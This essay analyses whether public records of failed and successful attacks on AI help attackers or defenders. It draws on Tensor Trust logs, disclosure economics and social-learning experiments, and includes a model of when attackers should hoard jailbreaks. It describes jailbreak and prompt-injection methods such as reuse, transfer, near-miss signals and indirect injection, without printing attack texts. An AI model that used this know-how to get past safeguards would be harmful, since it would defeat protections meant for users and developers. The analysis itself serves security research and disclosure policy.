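# How adversaries learn collectively from public records of failed attacks on AI

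## What a record of a failed attack contains and who can use it

People who try to get past the protections of AI systems mostly do it in writing, and that writing tends to survive in company logs, forum posts, contest archives, research papers and databases of reported flaws. Defenders read these records to find and fix weaknesses, but attackers can read many of them too. This raises the questions of whether publishing the records speeds up the discovery of new attacks and which side gains more from it. Security researchers debated the same questions about ordinary software long before chatbots existed.

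In Tensor Trust, a browser game from 2023, each player guards a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model, and other players try to talk the model into letting them in. Account owners can open a history of every attack on their account. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that each entry lists the attacker, the time, whether the attack worked and the amount of money transferred, and expands to show the attacker's full text and the model's reply.

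When an entry records a successful break-in, the account's owner can see which wording got past the instructions, rewrite those instructions, and run the same text against the new version to check that it no longer works. This is repair, a change to a system that makes a known attack or similar attacks work less often. The owner can also copy the text and send it to somebody else's account. This is reuse, which means using another person's attack text unchanged, or nearly so. The game's designers, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023), write in *Tensor Trust* that they gave players the history so that players could update their defences intelligently, and that players would probably also use successful attacks against other accounts.

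### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers want a language model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A safeguard is any training, filter or monitor meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or from falling under an attacker's control. Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that inspect what users send, what the model writes or what goes on inside it, and flag dangerous content. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a harmful request then has to get past several systems instead of one.

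A jailbreak is an input, or a way of using a model, that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that jailbreaks vary greatly in severity, from those that unblock only minor misbehaviour to those that unblock a wide range of harmful outputs. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. A famous one for early versions of ChatGPT was a block of text that users could attach to almost any forbidden question. Other jailbreaks work for only a single request.

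A prompt injection is text that makes an application built on a language model drop its owner's instructions and follow the attacker's. For example, a company that builds an email assistant writes instructions for the model, which reads them together with whatever the user types and whatever the emails contain. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the weaknesses of such applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, which means the model can treat text in the data as an instruction. The attacker may type the injection in directly or plant it in a web page or document that the system will later read. NIST calls the second method indirect prompt injection.

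A jailbreak defeats limits on what the model will do, and a prompt injection defeats the deployer's instructions. The two overlap in practice, since an attacker can inject text that also stops the model from refusing. The attacks in Tensor Trust are prompt injections.

### Two ways to fail

"Failed attack" can mean a blocked attempt, which did not work when somebody tried it, or a spent attack, which once worked but has since been detected or fixed by defenders. Refusals in a company's logs record blocked attempts, while an old forum thread of jailbreaks for a model that has since been retrained records spent attacks. People who say that a published attack "no longer works" mean that it is spent, which is less reassuring than it sounds.

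An attack found on one model or task can also work on another, which is called transfer. Models trained on similar data by similar methods can share a weakness, and a company that repairs its own model cannot repair a competitor's. A repair may also block the exact text of an attack but miss a variant that uses the same idea. The repair therefore stops that text from working only on a particular system and from a particular date.

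The maker of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall or update the copies already out. The maker can fix a flaw in the next release, but the old attack keeps working on each earlier copy until the person running it replaces it. Someone who holds the weights has little need of an old jailbreak, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing (NIST lists this as a separate attack, fine-tuning circumvention). An old prompt injection is more useful, because it targets an application that someone else built on an outdated copy, which the attacker cannot retrain.

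A blocked attempt doesn't prove that the attack can't work, either. Language models can answer the same input differently on different runs. In the game Tensor Trust, even players who had stolen the right access code sometimes had to enter it more than once. An attack may also fail against an unusually good defence but work against others. Some blocked attempts are near-misses, whose result looked partly like success. In Tensor Trust, this happens when the model's reply opens with the words that grant access but then continues, which the rules score as a failure.

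### Who can read which record

An attack record is any stored account of an attempted attack on an AI system. Kinds of attack records differ in who reads them and how much of the attack they contain.

| Kind of record | Who can read it | What it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Private log or report | The company's staff and anyone they choose to show | The full text and the reply |
| Log shown to its target | The owner of the account or system under attack | The full text, the reply and the outcome |
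| Forum or social media post | Anyone, including the developer | A text or screenshot that the poster believes works |
| Contest dataset | The organisers at first, then anyone after release | Successes and failures, often with the defence they met |
| Research paper | Anyone | The technique and test results, sometimes the text |
| Incident database | Often anyone | A description of an event or flaw and its effects |

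A private record may still be shared between some companies. Some developers run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks that could help with weapons of mass destruction. Participants sign agreements that bar them from publishing what they find, so the record stays with the company that received it. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement under which its member companies can share this kind of information with one another.

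Public records are a skewed sample of the attacks people try. Someone who posts on social media wants to show a jailbreak that worked and has little reason to list failed attempts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, a speaker who tests safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic complains that models look very easy to break on Twitter but perhaps very hard to break in the companies' own papers.

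Contest datasets correct for some of this, because organisers can keep everything. The public Tensor Trust data include time stamps and a number for each player, so a researcher can reconstruct the sequence of attacks one person tried, including those that failed. The players agreed to the release when they signed up. Outsiders now use the data for defence. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on teaching models whose instructions to put first, tests its method against attacks from Tensor Trust.

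Research papers vary most in what they disclose. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, names the general kinds of framing that succeeded but omits the exact prompts. The author's reason is that precise templates could help attackers without helping research much. Researchers who want to replicate the work can request the prompts.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A database that accepted only incidents would therefore contain few blocked attempts. Several incident databases, including the AI Incident Database, also accept reports of hazards and vulnerabilities, which are conditions that might lead to an incident but have not yet done so.

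### What a reader can learn

The most obvious thing a reader can take from a record is the text of a working attack, which they can reuse without understanding it. A defender can run the text as a test after every change to the system, and an attacker can send it to a new target. This is possible only if the record prints the text in full and the attack still works somewhere.

A technique is the idea behind the text, such as getting a model to play a character whose rules differ from its own. It still works after developers block any single wording, and a one-sentence summary can be enough to pass it on. CNAS treats the difference between technique and text as a matter of degree. Its proposed scale for how far a jailbreak has spread runs from an openly published technique to an openly published prompt. Someone can also copy an attack's text exactly and learn nothing from it. This can happen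 with attacks found by automated search, which Toyer and colleagues describe as often hard to interpret.

A record of blocked attacks shows which attempts failed. Attackers can use it to avoid repeating them, and defenders can use it to see which protections have held so far. But a good idea that was badly worded leaves the same log entry as a bad idea, so a reader may rule out an approach that would have worked with better wording. The record also becomes outdated, because a new version of the model may be vulnerable to attacks that the old one blocked.

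A record that includes the system's reply also shows how the defence reacted, whether with a flat refusal, a stock message from a filter or an answer that complied halfway. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004), an article on computer and network security, argues that secrecy protects a defence well against a first attack but far less well once attackers can probe it repeatedly and easily and learn from each probe. Chatbots are easy to probe, and a public record also lets people learn from others' probes without putting in the time or risking their own accounts.

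Defenders can learn all of this from the same record too. Written attacks differ from software exploits in how little work a reader must do to use them. A software exploit is typically a program written for particular versions of a particular product. A report of the underlying flaw may describe the bug but omit the program, so the reader has to write it, which takes skill, and perhaps adapt it to the target's machine. Chen and colleagues point out that a log entry displaying a prompt injection is already a copy of the attack.

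Some attacks on conventional software are also easy to copy. Ready-made exploit programs circulate, and SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases that NIST likens to prompt injection, consists of short pieces of text. Some attacks on AI, however, are harder to copy. A jailbreak that unfolds over a long conversation depends on the model's answer at each turn, and those answers may differ on a second attempt.

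### Three questions in one

Asking whether open records help attackers runs together three questions, and they need different evidence.

1. **Do people reuse recorded attacks?** Logs can answer this if they show who received a text and who sent it later. They need a comparison, though, because a popular text may reach the same person by several routes.
2. **Does reading records speed up cumulative discovery?** Cumulative discovery means finding new attacks by building on earlier attempts, as distinct from copying them. Logs are a poor guide here. A new attack that resembles an old one may descend from it, or it may be a case of rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same flaw independently. An experiment that gives some people other people's attempts, at random, and withholds them from the rest can separate the two.
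3. **Does repair outrun both?** This takes dates as well as counts: how soon attackers act on a published record, how soon defenders do, and what happens afterwards to the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, for the original text and for its variants.

The answers may differ. Heavy copying of a few known texts may do little damage if defenders have the same texts and patch quickly. Occasional new techniques could do more damage, even if hardly anyone copies anything. Swire likewise treats how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders as separate quantities, and both can be large.

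Repair also depends on who learns of the flaw first. Full disclosure means publishing a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay, called the embargo. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, writing about ordinary software for LSE Business Review, describe the trade-off. Immediate publication alerts users to protect themselves but also shows attackers where to look. A private report gives defenders a head start, but it removes public pressure to fix the flaw quickly, and some attackers may already have found it. Both rules work less well for open-weight models, because old copies will still be running when the embargo ends, however long it lasts.

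## What models of search and disclosure predict

Simple models show which facts determine how much attackers gain from public records, but they cannot measure the gain. The simplest one treats looking for a jailbreak as searching through a list.

### Searching a list together

In a hypothetical example, one of 1,000 candidate attacks on a system works. Ten attackers each test one candidate per round, in random order, without repeating their own tests. If they work separately, the first success takes about 91 rounds on average. If they pool their failures so that they test ten new candidates every round, it takes about 50.

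Sharing everything gives ten attackers only a modest gain, because people who pick at random from a long list seldom test the same candidate at first. After 50 rounds, ten attackers working separately have made 500 tests and covered about 400 different candidates. Duplicate tests become common later, but by then one of the attackers has often succeeded.

With k attackers and m working attacks, pooling failures speeds up the first success by a factor of about k(m + 1)/(mk + 1). If only one attack works, this factor approaches two as more attackers join but never exceeds it. If ten attacks work, ten attackers who pool their failures are only about 1.09 times as fast as ten who don't, because someone soon finds a working attack either way.

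Sharing a success saves attackers far more tests than sharing failures. Without sharing, each attacker needs about 500 tests, so ten attackers make about 5,000 before all of them have a working attack. If the first to succeed tells the others, the total falls to about 910, and pooling failures as well lowers it to about 500. A newcomer given a list of 500 failures still needs about 250 tests, but one given the working text needs a single test. Attackers who read public forums therefore lose little when people post only successes, though that habit makes the forums poor evidence.

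Two of the example's assumptions are questionable. Many real attackers start with the same obvious ideas rather than searching in random order. If all ten went down the list in the same order, they would be no faster than one attacker when working separately, and pooling would make them ten times as fast. The example also treats a failure as final. If the working attack succeeds only half the time, a group that crosses off each candidate after one failure has an even chance of discarding it, while attackers working separately will eventually try it again.

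### When a failure points somewhere

The largest simplification is that a failed attack reveals nothing about any other candidate. Under this assumption, a record of one failure saves a newcomer half a test on average.

Suppose instead that the 1,000 candidates fall into 50 families of 20, grouped by the idea behind them, and that every failed candidate in the right family is a recognisable near-miss. A newcomer with no record to read needs about 48 tests to find the right family and about ten more to find the attack within it. Someone who has read about a single near-miss can skip the first stage, which saves about 48 tests.

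Failure records can therefore matter a great deal for cumulative discovery even if they hardly matter for blind search. Their value depends on whether near-misses point towards success, and the Tensor Trust logs can help test this. A model's half-compliant reply may be an accident of wording, and a record full of such accidents would lead every reader to try the same fruitless approaches.

### The defender reads the same list

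The models so far leave out repair. For ordinary software, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, describes an ideal case in which openness doesn't change the balance between attackers and defenders. Suppose closing a system to outsiders makes every bug five times harder to find. An attacker now needs 50 minutes to find a bug that used to take ten. But the defender's testers slow down by the same factor, so they leave more of the easy bugs in place. After a long period of testing, the two effects cancel out, and new bugs turn up at a rate near K/t, where t is the time spent testing and K depends on how good the code was at the start.

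The proof assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson offers the result as a way to identify what gives one side an advantage in practice, much as economists use theorems about ideal auctions.

Slow repair favours attackers. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and observes that most network attacks at the time used published flaws that already had patches. Economists disagreed about how to respond to such delays. Eric Rescorla wanted later disclosure, while Arora, Telang and Xu wanted earlier disclosure or more liability for vendors.

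Similarity among bugs also breaks the symmetry, and Anderson gives an example close to the subject of attack records. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with special processors, which had existed for some 20 years when Anderson wrote. Few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to them before researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. This pattern is consistent with cumulative discovery, but the early papers may only have told clever people where to look, and this case doesn't let us separate that effect from what people learned from how the first attacks worked.

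Jailbreaks fit the benchmark poorly because many share a technique, so they are not independent, and a repair can miss the variants. Shared techniques can also help defenders. Anderson notes that when most reported software flaws were stack overflows, researchers and vendors built tools against the whole family.

### Few flaws or many

A repair helps the defender most when few other attacks work. If four of the 1,000 candidates in the earlier list work, a lone attacker needs about 200 tests on average to find one, and about 250 after the defender has removed one of the four. If 100 work, removing one raises the average from 9.9 tests to 10.0.

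Geer (2014) made the same point in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote at the Black Hat security conference: removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but undetectable if there are six thousand. Geer nonetheless proposed that the US government buy every software flaw on the market, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them all. That plan makes sense only if flaws are sparse enough for the government to buy most of them.

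In an extreme example from Anderson, a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who has already tested for a million hours has about one chance in a thousand of having found that same bug.

The value of fixing a flaw depends on how easy it is to find, as well as on how many others exist. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, thought that software flaws were plentiful, which suggests that attackers and defenders mostly find different ones. But Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went undiscovered for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. If people tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, fixing a flaw denies it to attackers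 who would soon have found it. For that reason, Schneier favoured fixing almost everything.

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned this into a condition. Suppose that a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows. Publishing it together with a fix leads to some harm, C_pub, because attackers learn of the flaw and many users are slow to install the patch. Keeping quiet leads to no harm unless somebody hostile rediscovers the flaw, with probability p. In that event there is a period of secret attacks, which costs C_priv, and then the flaw comes out and causes C_pub anyway. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

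p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If p, the chance that someone else will rediscover a flaw, is one in four, secret attacks must do more than three times as much harm as public ones for disclosure to reduce total harm. Rescorla thought secret attacks were less harmful than that. He also thought p was very small, since the data gave little sign that finders were using up the supply of flaws. His estimate assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. A critic on a cryptography mailing list objected that the bugs one person finds are the ones others are likely to find, and Rescorla conceded that the extent of rediscovery was an open question. Later estimates vary; The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* cites a RAND estimate of 5.7% a year.

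The most important part of Rescorla's paper for AI may be a footnote in which Rescorla concedes that the calculation changes if a maker can fix a flaw without disclosing it. Rescorla considered this generally impossible for open-source software, and mentioned persistent rumours that attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. But a company that runs its own chatbot can retrain the model or adjust a filter without releasing a patch, so it can get much of the benefit of repair while C_pub stays low. Publishing then needs another justification, such as warning other developers or putting pressure on a company that ignores private reports. Rescorla also limited the argument to new examples of known kinds of flaw, and allowed that research on new kinds could well be worth publishing.

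Whether jailbreaks are sparse or dense may depend on how hard they are to find. In December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers had broken every system they tried. But within six months the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models, and attacks involving biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. This pattern fits Schneier's description. Easy attacks can run out, at least for the topics that companies guard most closely, while harder ones remain. On this view, one more example of a familiar trick helps defenders little. *Do not write jailbreak papers*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that most new jailbreak papers look the same and no longer help anyone understand the weaknesses.

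### Who can apply the fix

Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders. Open-source programmers are right to prefer publicity when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers hardly at all, and soldiers are right to prefer secrecy when it helps attackers and not defenders. Information that helps neither side much is in effect already public, and information that helps both a great deal is best shared with selected defenders. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls the scheme semi-mathematical because it ranks effects as high or low without attaching numbers.

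The full text of a working jailbreak helps both attackers and defenders, so Swire's scheme points to selective sharing, as the Frontier Model Forum has arranged among its members. But selective sharing has limits, because Swire finds that publicity does the most good when a system has many users, when nobody can warn defenders without also reaching attackers, and when no authority can apply the fix for everyone. A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot meets few of these conditions, since one company can fix it for all its users. Prompt injections often meet all of them, because thousands of businesses may have built applications with the same weakness and nobody has a list of those businesses.

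*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft, uses a pit covered with leaves to illustrate the weakness of secrecy against repeated attacks. The pit catches the first intruder, who may warn others, and then everybody knows where it is. Intruders can walk past a hidden camera, however, many times without learning that it exists. A chatbot's refusal resembles the pit because it appears in the attacker's own record. A monitor that silently flags accounts for later review is more like the camera, and even a large public archive of failed attacks may reveal little about the monitor.

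Swire suggests that defenders keep changing their defenses, for example by varying software from copy to copy, so that what attackers have already learned stops being useful. In the same draft, Swire also warns against assuming that all attackers learn at once. Unskilled attackers who follow a script often get stuck when a step doesn't work, and the security experts Swire interviewed thought that knowledge of attacks spread surprisingly slowly. This is less reassuring for a jailbreak that works from a single pasted text, because the attacker has no long series of steps to get through.

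### Why lessons from software may not carry over

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) break down how publishing AI research that people could misuse helps attackers and defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe begin with what attackers would have known without publication. If an attacker would have made the same discovery alone or heard of it from other attackers, publication changes little. Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and ask researchers what decision they would want the whole field to make.

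Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow research, how much they need beyond the publication, and whether they can turn a description of a defence into a way around it. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone. Ready-made code or a jailbreak printed in full widens the zone to include people with very little skill. A paper that describes only the technique doesn't help those people, at least until somebody else writes the jailbreak for them.

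Defenders may also know about a weakness already. Disclosing it helps them little when everyone can see the danger, and a lot when the system has many hidden weaknesses. The benefit also depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists and what it costs to spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which had to be done lock by lock, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

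Disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw once automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw without the disclosure, because software flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the case for publishing software flaws does not extend to AI research, because much misuse of AI exploits people's habits instead of code. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. No patch can change people's habit of recognising colleagues by their voices. Software that detects fakes would help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening telephone calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. The defenders are also often large technology companies with many AI researchers,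 who could have made the discovery themselves and so gain less from reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

They wrote after OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the larger versions of its text generator, GPT-2, and were concerned with the misuse of AI tools, not attacks on AI systems. With a jailbreak, the thing that needs repair is once again a product, and its maker can often change it centrally, which weakens their main argument. But another of their tests, whether a weakness is superficial or built into the foundations, is less favorable to defenders. If prompt injection comes from the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, as NIST holds, a filter for known attack texts does not add the missing channel, even if it can spread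 through a hosted AI system as easily as a software update.

### Attackers who wait

Everything above assumes that attackers use an attack when they find it, but they might prefer to save it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from July 2026, considers an attacker who can use a strong jailbreak now or keep it for a more capable model. Using the jailbreak makes it easier for others to discover and patch, so the attacker has a reason to choose carefully when to use it.

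Waiting is risky because the jailbreak may stop working. Let h be its half-life, the number of months in which its chance of still working falls by half. After a wait of D months that chance is 2^(−D/h). Waiting also pays, because better models do more valuable work. Let t be the number of months in which AI capability doubles. The post assumes that every doubling adds the same amount of value, so a jailbreak that earns $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting, relative to using the jailbreak today, is then

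2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t).

To find the best D, compare what one more month adds and takes away. It raises the value by a proportion of 1/(t + D), which shrinks as the wait goes on. It lowers the chance of success by a constant proportion, (ln 2)/h, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The attacker should stop waiting when the two are equal, at

D = h/ln 2 − t,

or use the jailbreak at once if this comes out negative. For t the post takes 4.3 months, which is how fast the length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling, by the measurements of the evaluation group METR.

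| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance that it still works | Expected value (immediate use = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 39% | 7.8 |

If the half-life is less than about three months, waiting is never worthwhile. According to a study that the post cites, the median life of an unpublished software exploit is roughly five years.

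If attackers reason this way, the attacks people see today are a poor guide to the attacks that exist, and safeguards look stronger than they are. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but reports no cases. For software flaws, there is at least indirect evidence of stockpiling. Schneier noted that Stuxnet, the US-Israeli cyberweapon, used four unpublished flaws in a single operation, and inferred that its makers must have had 100 or more.

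In the model, publishing attempts can shorten a jailbreak's half-life. The more attempts people publish, the more likely it is that some record contains the hoarder's jailbreak or a close relative, and that developers will block it. If this cuts the half-life from 12 months to six, the hoarder's best waiting time drops from 13 months to 4.4, and the jailbreak loses about a third of its value to its owner. If the half-life falls below three months, hoarding ends, and the attack appears earlier, against a weaker model. These effects depend on developers acting on the records, and according to the post, new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. An attack unlike any published one keeps its long half-life, however many records of other attacks appear.

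With a half-life of six months, the attacker gains only about 20% by waiting, so a little impatience cancels the gain. Suppose the attacker also has an even chance every six months of losing the buyer or the opportunity. The two risks together give a half-life of three months, and the attacker then has nothing to gain by waiting.

The assumption about value matters even more. The post acknowledges that value might level off or grow faster than linearly. If value doubles whenever capability does, the expected value becomes 2^(D/t − D/h). The attacker then does best to use the jailbreak at once if its half-life is shorter than 4.3 months, and to keep it indefinitely if the half-life is longer. The original best wait of 4.4 months no longer applies. Faster growth does not always favour waiting. With a half-life of four months, the best wait is about six weeks under the original formula and zero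 under the doubling version.

Attackers wait less when the value of a successful attack levels off as models improve. Someone who wants one piece of information that today's model can already supply gains nothing by waiting for a better model, so their best choice is to ask now, whatever the half-life.

Other attackers have no use for current models, and the post suggests that some skilled groups are staying out of jailbreaking for this reason. If the model they need is a year away, they will wait a year, and a shorter half-life for jailbreaks won't make them attack sooner. It only lowers the chance that a jailbreak they hold today will still work by then. If publication cuts the half-life from 12 months to six, that chance falls from 50% to 25%.

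## Randomised experiments on sharing unfinished work

In the experiments that best isolate the effect of seeing other people's unfinished attempts, participants wrote genetics software, designed virtual arrowheads or mixed imaginary medicines rather than attacking AI. The researchers decided at random who could see whose work, so the results can't be explained simply by skilled people reading more of other people's work.

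### An open contest and a closed one

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest for 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions. Entrants had to write a program that compares and labels a large set of genetic sequences, a problem supplied by researchers at Harvard Medical School. An automatic test scored each version an entrant submitted for speed and accuracy.

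Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the entrants by skill, then took them three at a time and randomly assigned one to each of three groups of about 244. People in the closed group could see one another's scores, but no code until the contest ended. In the open group, everyone could read every program and its score as soon as its author submitted it. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second. Three specialists then checked each program for ten basic techniques and counted every distinct combination as a separate approach.

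| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (scale of 0 to 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced the best program with less work. Its active members submitted about three programs each and reported working 10 hours, compared with seven programs and 14 hours in the closed group. Nearly all of them read other people's code, averaging 34 programs each. Their scores climbed together, while scores in the closed group rose and fell independently.

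The open group's gain was all among the best results, since its median was slightly lower than the closed group's. The best results may matter most for attacks on AI, because anyone can copy the best attack once it is public.

Boudreau and Lakhani describe this as a trade-off. When work is visible, people can improve it instead of repeating it, but they have less reason to do original work and explore less widely. The data support the benefit more firmly than the two drawbacks. A gap of 46 to 33 participants between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in nine, though Boudreau and Lakhani report it as significant, and more clearly so after adjusting for skill. The prizes also differed. In the closed group, all the money went to the five best programs each week, while in the open group, half of it went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. The smaller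 prizes for winning in the open group may have put some people off.

The open group tried 30% fewer approaches, but it also submitted 69% fewer programs. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that lower effort may explain part of the drop in approaches. They also found that the open group's submissions were more concentrated on a few approaches, and that every submission used an approach from the better half, ranked by the highest score anyone achieved with it. That ranking is partly circular, because the open group's own high scores helped determine it.

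Boudreau and Lakhani warn that they ran each condition only once, because they wanted groups large enough to behave like a real population of inventors. Members of the open group influenced one another, so a single very good early program could have raised every later score. The mixed group served as a partial check, and most of its results fell between those of the other two groups. They also caution that the open group's better performance is not a general finding, and expect only the trade-offs to carry over to other settings. On a different problem, early sharing might have kept everyone working on a poor approach.

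### Whether fast sharing narrows the search

Researchers can repeat the comparison many times with small groups, but their results conflict. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the most valuable spot on a map, sharing information through different networks. People who shared did better on average than people who worked alone, and networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones.

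*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested 144 students in groups of six and found that groups did better when they shared more slowly. Each student had 72 turns to mix ingredients into a medicine. Some mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and the best medicines needed advanced ingredients from both. In 12 groups, all six members saw one another's mixtures and scores after every turn. In the other 12, students worked in isolated pairs for the first 36 turns and then made short visits to other pairs.

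Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found the advanced ingredients from both paths, and none of the fully connected groups did. The fully connected groups led early, but reached their best medicine after 35 turns on average and then stopped improving. In almost 70% of cases, students adopted a useful new ingredient within two turns of its discovery. A whole group would soon be on the same path, and nobody was willing to go back to low-scoring mixtures to start on the other.

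Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement to differences between the tasks. A player on Mason and Watts's map can jump from a mediocre spot to any other in one move, but a player who is far along one path in the medicine game loses points by switching. Attacks on AI probably include both kinds of problem. Someone whose jailbreak fails can try an unrelated one with almost no effort, but an attack that must get past several safeguards may need techniques that people developed separately.

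Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, also found that groups did better with slow sharing, in an experiment with 180 participants skilled in statistics. In each of eight paired contests, members of one group could see the best statistical models from their whole group, while members of the other saw only the work of four neighbours. The slow-sharing group won all eight. Its best model was 20% better on average, and it found 36% more distinct solutions. People in both groups spent the same share of their turns exploring, but in the fast-sharing groups 64% copied the leading model in the first round and then explored from the same starting point. The software may have exaggerated this effect, because it returned people to their previous model whenever a change made it worse, whereas an attacker can persist with an idea that does badly at first.

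People can also work on a problem together instead of copying. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) used computer simulations and found that groups that only copied their better-performing members often did worse than people working alone. Groups that mostly copied did better in networks that spread information slowly, while groups that mostly collaborated did better in highly connected ones. An archive of attacks mainly supports copying. A forum where members discuss why an attempt failed also supports collaboration, so its members may be less likely to all pursue the same idea.

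### Copying successes and learning from failures

Payoff-biased copying is psychologists' term for imitating whoever is doing best. Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, tested when it helps most. Eighty students designed virtual arrowheads, which were scored out of 1,000 after each hunt. Some worked alone, while others could copy any of five artificial players whose scores they could see. In one version of the task, designs close to the best scored well, so students could work towards it through gradual improvements. In the other, most designs close to the best scored no better than bad ones.

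By the last hunt, students who could copy led those working alone by 162 points in the first version and 231 in the second. A jailbreak attempt that gets a flat refusal resembles the second version, because the refusal doesn't show how close the attempt came. This makes a working jailbreak from someone else especially valuable.

Even so, the students copied on only 25% of hunts in the first version and 31% in the second, although those who copied more scored higher. Mesoudi had earlier found the same reluctance in another Western sample, while *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (Mesoudi and colleagues, 2015) found more copying among students in mainland China. The fact that people could read a record, in Tensor Trust or anywhere else, therefore doesn't show how much they copied from it.

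*Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* (Nakawake and Kobayashi, 2022) used a simpler version of the arrowhead task to test the effect of seeing only failures. After a first season in which everyone worked alone, 40 students regularly saw designs that scored better than their own last one, 40 saw only designs that scored worse, and 40 continued alone.

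| Average score | Saw better designs | Saw worse designs | Worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second season | 822 | 638 | 626 |
| Third season | 797 | 627 | 639 |

Seeing failures did not help students significantly, though they studied the failures for as long as others studied successes. Each failure was the student's own last design with one feature changed for the worse, so changing that feature in the opposite direction would usually have helped. In Nakawake and Kobayashi's simulations, players who followed this rule beat players who worked alone in the third season, but only in the early hunts of the second. The students may have found the reasoning too hard, or it may have distracted them from their own trials. Software has neither problem, so an attacker who feeds blocked attempts into an automated search might gain more from them than one who reads them.

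The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, and it tested failures without successes. Nakawake and Kobayashi cite a study in which three-year-olds learned to use a tool better after seeing both a mistake and the correct method than after seeing only the correct method. Attackers may therefore learn more from a record of both failed and successful attacks than from a list of refusals.

Field evidence on organisations looks more favourable to learning from failure. Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations that launch rockets and satellites learned more from failures than from successes, and kept that knowledge longer. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), a summary from Desai's university, Desai advised managers to analyse small failures and near-misses and to openly share what they learned.

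But launch failures were not randomly assigned. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) applied the standard statistical method for such studies to simulated data in which no learning took place, and still got strong, significant results. When they used improved methods on liver transplant records, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure. The rocket result may be right, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Engineers also have far more to examine after a failed launch than a person has after a model refuses their prompt.

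### What to expect from attack records

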